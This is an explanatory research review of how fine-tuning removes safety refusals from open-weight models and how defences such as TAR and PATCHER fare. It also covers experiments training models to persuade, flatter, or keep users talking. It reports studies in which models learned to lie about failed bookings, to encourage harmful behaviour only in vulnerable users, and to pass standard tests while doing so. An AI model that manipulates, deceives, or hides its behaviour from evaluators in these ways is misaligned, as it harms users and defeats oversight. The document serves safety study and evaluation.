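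Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products could therefore weaken the refusals without noticing. A ban on attempts to remove safeguards, like the one in Inkling's policy, may not cover this, because the company wasn't trying to remove them.

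A company that hosts a model can limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning because it runs the training and can add examples of safe behaviour. When the researchers mixed 100 such examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 23% of the requests, down from 91.8% without them. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave the safe examples out.

Removing safeguards is still cheap. Fine-tuning proceeds in training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the program processes a batch of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even if a model withstands thousands of these steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

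### Why trained refusals are shallow

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They compared models that had received safety training with the raw versions that had not. At each position in a harmful answer, they calculated how far apart the two models' predictions were, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

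*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to *v* as the next token, *q*(*v*) is the raw model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *D* is zero when the two models' probabilities match. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, meaning that the two models continued a harmful answer similarly once it was under way.

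In a second experiment, the raw version of Llama 2, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% were harmful. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than an opening phrase.

Ordinary safety training does little to extend safeguards beyond the first few tokens of an answer. People who write example refusals do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing, so the training data contains few recoveries. In the later stage, where the model is rewarded for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely reaches harmful content and so is rarely penalised for it. Harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most, which helps explain why so few training steps are enough to remove the safeguards.

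Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and turn into refusals. This made it more resistant to several attacks that don't change the weights, such as writing the first words of a harmful answer for the model. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much training can change the opening tokens of the model's answers. A host could require its customers to use this method, but a person who has downloaded the weights could choose not to.

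Another explanation is that models receive far less safety training than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that tuned models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. By their mathematical argument, further fine-tuning erodes safety training far more than it erodes pretraining, possibly by orders of magnitude. Elasticity increased with model size and the amount of pretraining text, so larger models may not keep their refusals any better.

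Two papers from 2026 examine why harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if fine-tuning starts by moving the weights only in directions on which refusals do not depend, the curvature of the problem bends the path back towards the sensitive weights as training continues. Under three conditions that the paper sets out, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time would multiply the loss by 16. Defences that check only the direction of the first steps would miss this later change.

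*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning weakened refusals to a similar degree whether the examples conflicted strongly with the model's safety training, conflicted little or were picked at random. These results contradict the hope that a few bad examples hidden in a harmless dataset do most of the harm, so that a host could find and delete them. The model could still recognise harmful requests internally, but fine-tuning had disrupted the later processing that turns recognition into refusal.

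### Filtering and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used two filters. The first picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list. The second, a small language model trained partly on expert-labelled examples, checked whether those documents were about the unwanted subjects. The filters needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. A stricter version used only the first filter and removed every document it flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

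The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on questions about related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

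Those later safeguards included unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous text while keeping it unchanged on harmless text. It worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights. Fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology then quickly undid it, but had no effect on the filtered models. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of deliberate fine-tuning, so unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than it removes it.

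A model trained on data filtered to exclude a fact can still use that fact if a user pastes it into the conversation or connects the model to a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers note that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little.

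They also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the model's score on the dangerous subjects. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think finding good training text is harder. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands. Filtering can therefore make restoring specialist knowledge considerably more expensive, but how much more is uncertain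 because the models were small by current standards and had not been trained as chatbots.

### Training against a simulated fine-tuner

Another approach trains a finished model with the aim of preserving its safeguards if someone fine-tunes it after release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, attacks it by fine-tuning, checks how much of the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights so that more would survive next time. The developer repeats this cycle many times.

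Mathematically, this is one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem belongs to the simulated fine-tuner, who starts from the developer's weights *θ* and takes several training steps towards a harmful goal:

*a*(*θ*) = *θ* + *Δ*

*Δ* is the total change those steps make, and *a*(*θ*) is the set of weights the fine-tuner ends up with. The outer problem belongs to the developer, who looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

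*λ*₁ · E[*T*(*a*(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ · *R*(*θ*)

*T* is the tamper-resistance loss. A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and this one is small when the safeguard still works after the attack. The developer calculates it on examples of the material the safeguard should block. E means the average over a range of simulated attacks. *R* is the retain loss, which is small when the model remains useful. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much weight the developer gives to safety after an attack and to usefulness, respectively.

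The retain loss has two parts:

*R*(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*θ*, *x*) + ‖*h*(*θ*, *x*) − *h*(*θ*₀, *x*)‖²]

In this formula, E is the average over harmless texts *x*. The first part, *ℓ*, is the model's error in predicting the next token of *x*. In the second part, *h* is the model's internal activity as it processes *x*, *θ*₀ is the set of weights before hardening, and the double bars measure the distance between the old activity and the new. This part keeps the hardening from changing how the model processes harmless text.

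Solving the problem exactly would require calculating how every small change in *θ* affects each step of the simulated attack, which takes a great deal of computation. TAR avoids this by treating *Δ* as fixed when adjusting *θ*. This approximation makes the method feasible, but it is still computationally demanding because the developer has to run new attacks for every adjustment.

The choice of *T* matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the fine-tuner's prediction error as large as possible, the model learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few steps of an attack, after which the fine-tuner recovered. For weapons knowledge, they therefore rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain, with its predictions spread over many possible tokens. This eventually held back the simulated fine-tuner for the whole attack. For refusals, they used a loss that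 rewards preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against as many as 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The paper assumed a fine-tuner with limited computing, enough for 500 steps, for example. It excluded anyone able to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since such a person could train a model without safeguards. These assumptions leave out many people who could not train a large model from scratch but could easily afford more than 500 steps.

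### What TamperBench found

Researchers who invent a defence usually test it themselves. They often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. Differences in test methods make the claims hard to compare.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. Two kinds of tampering fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate accidental tampering, and six used harmful data in different forms. The ninth altered the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights.

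For each model and each kind of tampering, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. It excluded any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, the program could have selected models that complied with every request but were too damaged to give useful answers.

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Average scores for the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, so a fine-tuner would not need to find the most effective one. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 billion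 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.88 and 0.93.

The developers' own training after pretraining had no consistent effect on scores after tampering. The finished Qwen3 models scored slightly lower than the raw versions, but the finished Llama 3 models scored slightly higher. The Llama models seem to have become better at answering harmful questions, while refusing about as often.

TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18 before any tampering. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model that had lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score for a modest gain in resistance.

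Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR reduced the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four defences changed the average by 0.04 or less on the two chat models. The remaining two nearly eliminated the Llama models' general ability, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70.

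Defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a raw Llama 3 model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, the scores stayed at 0.82 or above. A defence like this might protect a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly, or help a host that limits how long customers can train. It would do little to stop someone who wanted to remove the safeguards and could keep training.

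### Longer simulated attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper from June, blames the weakness of earlier defences on practice attacks that were too short. Its method, PATCHER, simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, *δ*. The developer then reuses *δ* for the next 1,000 adjustments, where TAR would need new attacks each time. The developer minimises

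*α* · *L*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(*θ*)

where *L* is the model's error in producing safe answers. The first part asks for safe answers after the attack and the second for safe answers before it. The researchers set *α* to 0.5, which gives them equal weight. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and the defence ran in parallel on more hardware.

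The main tests used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered in a fully harmful way after this fine-tuning, first for the version with ordinary safety training and then for the version with PATCHER. AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI are standard sets of harmful requests.

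| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection the developer practised on | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| Second collection | 70.4 → 37.1 | 29.8 → 18.8 | 66.6 → 47.8 |
| Third collection | 76.1 → 71.4 | 25.2 → 15.7 | 71.1 → 57.3 |

PATCHER did well when the attacker used the kind of data the developer had practised on. It did much worse with the third collection, where the improvement on AdvBench was smaller than the variation between runs. Real fine-tuners choose their own data, so the lower rows are probably a better guide to what would happen after release. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. But the hardened model remained about as easy to fine-tune for maths, so PATCHER avoids at least some of the damage TAR did to usefulness.

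In the same tests, the TAR model did worse than one with ordinary safety training, giving harmful answers to 91.2% of the AdvBench requests after the first kind of attack. TAR's inventors had reported much better results. PATCHER's figures also come from its own inventors, and outside testers might find attacks that the inventors did not consider.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also accept that others will remove the safeguards and test what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

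The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity, and compared the results with o3, a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

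The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. It failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave it hints, and most of its mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

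The tests also provided evidence on filtering. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data and had not done the same for o4-mini. Half of the material may be enough for a model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed nearly everything they could find on their subjects.

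OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says that the results contributed to the company's decision to release the model. This kind of test suits that decision because OpenAI would have learned little about what others could turn the model into if it had only measured how often the released version refuses. If the worst version had been much more dangerous than anything already available, OpenAI could have withheld the weights.

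The test could not prevent harm after gpt-oss was released, because OpenAI could not withdraw copies that others had downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosted. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

The comparison was also imperfect because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since better tools or more specialist data might have drawn out more ability. They warn against considering only how much each release adds, because a series of small additions could eventually make open-weight models very dangerous.

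Few developers seem to test how their models behave with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers had done so thoroughly. By March 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues knew of a published pre-release test of deliberate fine-tuning. Developers may have run others privately. OpenAI's test covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it did not estimate how manipulative a fine-tuned version could become.

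### Real fine-tuners and ordinary skills

Experiments like these can measure how many steps or dollars an attack takes, but not how many people would make the effort. In all of them, the researchers were removing the safeguard as part of their job, whereas a hobbyist might give up after one failed attempt or download an uncensored model that someone else has made.

The average effort needed to remove a safeguard may not matter much, because people can share the modified model. If a defence stops 99 hobbyists but the hundredth uploads an uncensored model, the other 99 can use it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and that developers can hope only to make the work burdensome. They consider it unclear whether developers can make it burdensome enough to matter. On this view, safeguards might delay or discourage harmful fine-tuning but cannot strictly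 prevent it.

The most durable results came from filtering specialist biology out of training text, and they may not extend to other kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge.

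If they are right, filtering would probably do little to prevent a manipulative companion, which needs only ordinary conversational skills. The refusal tests are also inconclusive here, because they mostly measure whether a model answers an openly harmful request. A companion app's user may ask only for a chat and receive a guilt-inducing message when trying to leave.

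## Experiments that train models to persuade, comfort or retain users

A manipulative companion app needs a model that can influence users, make them feel understood and keep them talking, even if it never answers forbidden questions. Researchers have trained models to do each of these three things, mostly using open-weight models and sometimes through a developer's own hosted service. Their results give some idea of how easily a third party could do the same, and whether any safeguard would detect it.

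### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change people's political opinions, in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

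The researchers tried two ways of making the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 more persuasive. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, so that the models would imitate them. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The second method used a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the other person. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one that the reward model scored highest. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3. The small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

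In a statement from the University of Oxford, Hackenburg described this as fine-tuning small models to match huge proprietary ones. That is slightly imprecise, because the reward model only chose among Llama's replies. It did not change Llama's weights, so a developer inspecting them would find no signs of tampering. The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, which therefore accepted a job whose sole purpose was to predict what would change people's minds.

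The more persuasive systems worked mostly by making more factual claims, and the reward model slightly increased the share of claims that were inaccurate. The 3-point gain may not apply to companions that plead with users to stay, because that is quite different from arguing about housing policy. The participants were also paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

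### Warmth

Friendliness is the trait that companion makers most obviously want. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned four open-weight models on the rewritten conversations, using LoRA on two or three data-centre graphics processors, and did the same training on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service.

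The researchers tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, a tendency called sycophancy.

To check that fine-tuning in general was not the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

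The warm models still refused openly harmful requests about as often as before. Qi and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept examples of refusals in their training data. A company could easily do the same, and its model would then pass a refusal test while agreeing more readily with unhappy users.

Warmth and medical mistakes may be connected to manipulation and attempts to keep users talking, though they are distinct. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context makes models more sycophantic. It argues that users who feel validated are more likely to continue a conversation, disclose more and eventually defer to the model's judgement.

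### Approval and engagement

An older experiment comes closer to manipulation because it rewarded a model for pleasing its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

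Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to return to drugs or violence, because those clients approved. In another setting, it told customers that a failed booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated clients respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those clients from hints in their background, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else. Nobody had instructed it to exploit vulnerable people. It learned to single them out because that was the only way to earn approval from both groups.

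Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. They also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but some harmful habits survived because the model could learn them from borderline conversations the filter let through. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to talk customers out of the trip instead.

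El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simpler method on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. For social media, for example, the model wrote two posts about a news article and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA to minimise

*L*(*θ*) = −E[log *π*(*m* | *a*)]

Here *a* is the article, *m* is the post that most of the audience preferred, and *π*(*m* | *a*) is the probability that a model with weights *θ* writes that post. E is the average over articles. Lowering *L* makes the model more likely to write the preferred posts. The formula has no term for truth or harm, so they affect training only if they influence the audience's choice.

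After this training, Qwen's posts beat the original model's in about 55% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. Llama's posts won about 53% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6%. Harmful side effects were common but not universal across the paper's tests of sales, election and social media messages, and most were small in absolute terms.

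The audiences in both experiments were language models, so neither shows how people would respond over time to models trained this way. El and Zou did run one check with people, who preferred product descriptions from a tuned Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Attachment over four weeks

The closest experiment to a real companion product lasted a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted Llama 3.1 70B while it ran. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside the model, and added it to the model's internal activity:

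*h′* = *h* + *λv*

where *h* is the original activity, *v* is the vector for seeking a relationship with the user, and *λ* sets the strength. At *λ* = 1 the model joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. At *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which anyone who downloads the weights has and the customer of a hosted service normally does not.

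The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different strengths of relationship-seeking, and they talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to wanting something more while liking it less. They found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

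These averages are modest, and a few minutes a day is far less than some people spend with companion apps. The participants had consented, and the researchers monitored their welfare. A lonely user of a commercial app might react more strongly, but an experiment that tried to make such a person dependent would be hard to justify.

A company can get some of these effects through prompting alone. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were already persuasive when told to persuade, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may make a trait harder to remove. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that negative patterns of thinking persisted more in fine-tuned models than in models that had only been told to imitate them. A rule that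 covered only fine-tuning would still let a company write a manipulative prompt.

### Why refusals and data filters miss it

Users of a manipulative companion don't make openly harmful requests, so a company can build one without removing the safeguard that makes the model refuse them. A licence term against removing safeguards may therefore not apply.

Filtering the original training text is no more promising. Guilt, flattery and reassurance appear throughout novels, advice columns and ordinary conversation, unlike the specialist biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. A model that has learned how to comfort a grieving person has probably also learned what makes that person feel guilty. Removing all such text would make the model a poor companion and probably a poor assistant. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference from their biology results.

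Some developers want models with these social skills. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to imitate human psychology, including irrational biases and antagonism, partly for use in companion products. The researchers released the models and data openly, but acknowledge that the models could produce manipulative content and recommend that anyone building on them add safety measures. As with Inkling, that advice helps only if a company using the models wants to follow it.

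### Two training sets for one companion

Suppose a company prepares two sets of 1,000 conversations for fine-tuning an AI companion. Every conversation ends with the user saying they have to go.

In the supportive set, when a user leaves to meet a friend, the companion wishes them a lovely evening. In the other set, it does the same, then asks what the friend is like or mentions a story it hasn't told yet. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) lists cruder tactics, such as implying that the user is leaving too soon or that the chatbot will suffer, but the company leaves most of these out. The companion responds to 50 of the 1,000 farewells in the supportive set with a new question or a teaser, compared with 700 in the other set.

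A filter for abuse, sexual content or weapons would pass both sets. A language model that read each conversation separately might flag the occasional plea not to leave, if the host had instructed it to look for one. It would be unlikely to flag a question about a friend, because a kind person might ask the same thing.

A screen could distinguish the two sets by how often the companion prolongs a farewell, which is 5% of the time in one set and 70% in the other. But the host would have to think of checking farewells and then decide what rate is too high. A language-practice app, for example, might ask many questions near the end of a conversation for good reasons.

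The company could also avoid writing any teasers by taking a million ordinary conversations from its app and training on the thousand in which users stayed longest. Every example would be a real, friendly chat, and the host would never see the rule that selected them. This might not work. Imitating successful conversations barely helped Hackenburg and colleagues, while El and Zou got a small gain from selecting winning messages. Rewarding the model directly for keeping users, much as Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, might work better. A host might notice that kind of reward if the training ran on its service, but a company that had downloaded the weights could train without a host.

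### Testing the finished model

A host could test the finished model instead of screening the training data, because a companion that discourages people from leaving has to do so in its replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of whether a model tries to draw users back, undermines their other relationships or claims to have feelings. The company's second companion would probably do worse on this test than the first, so testing the model looks more useful than screening the data.

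Deciding when a model has failed is the hard part. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a language model played four users, including a recently widowed retiree, who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns. The study included 800 conversations with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two models scored every reply from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the attachment. One of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4, had also played the users.

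The judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, with Claude Haiku 4.5 encouraging attachment least and an older Grok model most. They disagreed much more about how serious the behaviour was.

| Result | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in ordinary conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest-scoring model compared with the lowest | 7.1 times | 2.4 times |
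| Models that scored significantly higher when users showed every kind of attachment | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Significant results when users showed one kind of attachment | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

In 10 of the 24 comparisons in the last row, the effect was significant under one judge but not the other. A benchmark like this can help a buyer choose between models, but a host that rejected every model above a fixed score would get very different results depending on the judge.

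The judges' task is difficult partly because supportive replies can encourage dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined conversations with companion chatbots and found that users became dependent after repeatedly receiving emotional support. One chatbot told a user that it hurt to see them "remain stuck". A friend might say that out of concern, and the sentence alone doesn't show whether it harmed the user.

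Counting manipulative phrases is also a poor way to measure whether they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. One version was instructed to use manipulative techniques, while another had the same hidden goal but no such instructions.

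In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's, yet the two changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which a hidden incentive alone influenced people nearly as much as explicit psychological tactics. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, where guilt might work better than in an argument about policy.

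A related problem is that a company that tuned its companion for the most attachment might end up with one that scored only a little higher for relationship-seeking than ordinary chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, and that the most intense version put people off. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat relationship-seeking, at *λ* = 0.28.

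A model can also behave well for testers while treating some users badly. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on the model that targeted 2% of its users, and it scored the same as before training. Those tests were not designed to find manipulation. A newer test with lonely or dependent characters might do better, but only if the tester played the kind of person the model had learned to exploit.

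## Measurements of licence terms and modified models on sharing sites

Outside the laboratory, researchers study what third parties have done with released models by looking at model-sharing sites, where people upload altered models, and GitHub, where programmers publish their applications' code. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face alone. That is too many to test, so most studies rely on the labels on each model's page, which give its licence and often the model it came from. Uploaders fill in these labels themselves, and many leave them blank.

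### How many models carry use restrictions

In 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* examined the licence labels of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. It found that 12.1% of models had behavioural-use licences, in which it included the Llama and Gemma licences and the RAIL family, and 61.5% had open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0. Only about 650,000 of the models had a licence label, so these percentages must refer to that group. On that basis, roughly 79,000 models carried use restrictions, less than 5% of the 1.7 million.

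The paper presents this as growing adoption, and the number of restricted models probably did grow. But it also cites an earlier study in which the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022, so the share may have fallen since then, or the two studies may have counted differently. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that machine-learning licences, a similar category, made up 19.0% of the licence labels on models in April 2025. Either way, a large majority of licensed models had no use restrictions to pass on.

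### From a model to its fine-tuned versions

Many licences require a fine-tuned model to keep the licence terms of the model it started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models, used the models' labels to assemble family trees, and compared each model's licence with its parent's. The licence differed in 14.98% of 320,065 cases, a change called licence drift.

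To find out which way licences tend to change, the researchers counted the changes in each direction between the 20 most common ones. They drew arrows in the more common direction, so if 900 models went from licence X to licence Y and 100 went from Y to X, the arrow pointed from X to Y. They then looked for the order of licences that would make as many arrows as possible point forwards. In the best order, 132 of the 140 arrows pointed forwards, whereas no order could make much more than half do so if people changed licences at random.

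The old Gemma licence came first in that order, followed by the licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 and then two RAIL licences. MIT was ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. The order generally ran from restricted to unrestricted, although the licences for BLOOM and Llama 3.3 both came after MIT. When a model had a different licence from its Gemma-licensed parent, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

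That change removes a rule about companion apps. The old Gemma terms prohibited sexually explicit content, with "sexual chatbots" as an example, and required anyone who distributed a modified model to pass on the agreement. A company that downloads a derivative labelled Apache 2.0 doesn't see these rules and, like company C in the hypothetical case, probably hasn't agreed to them.

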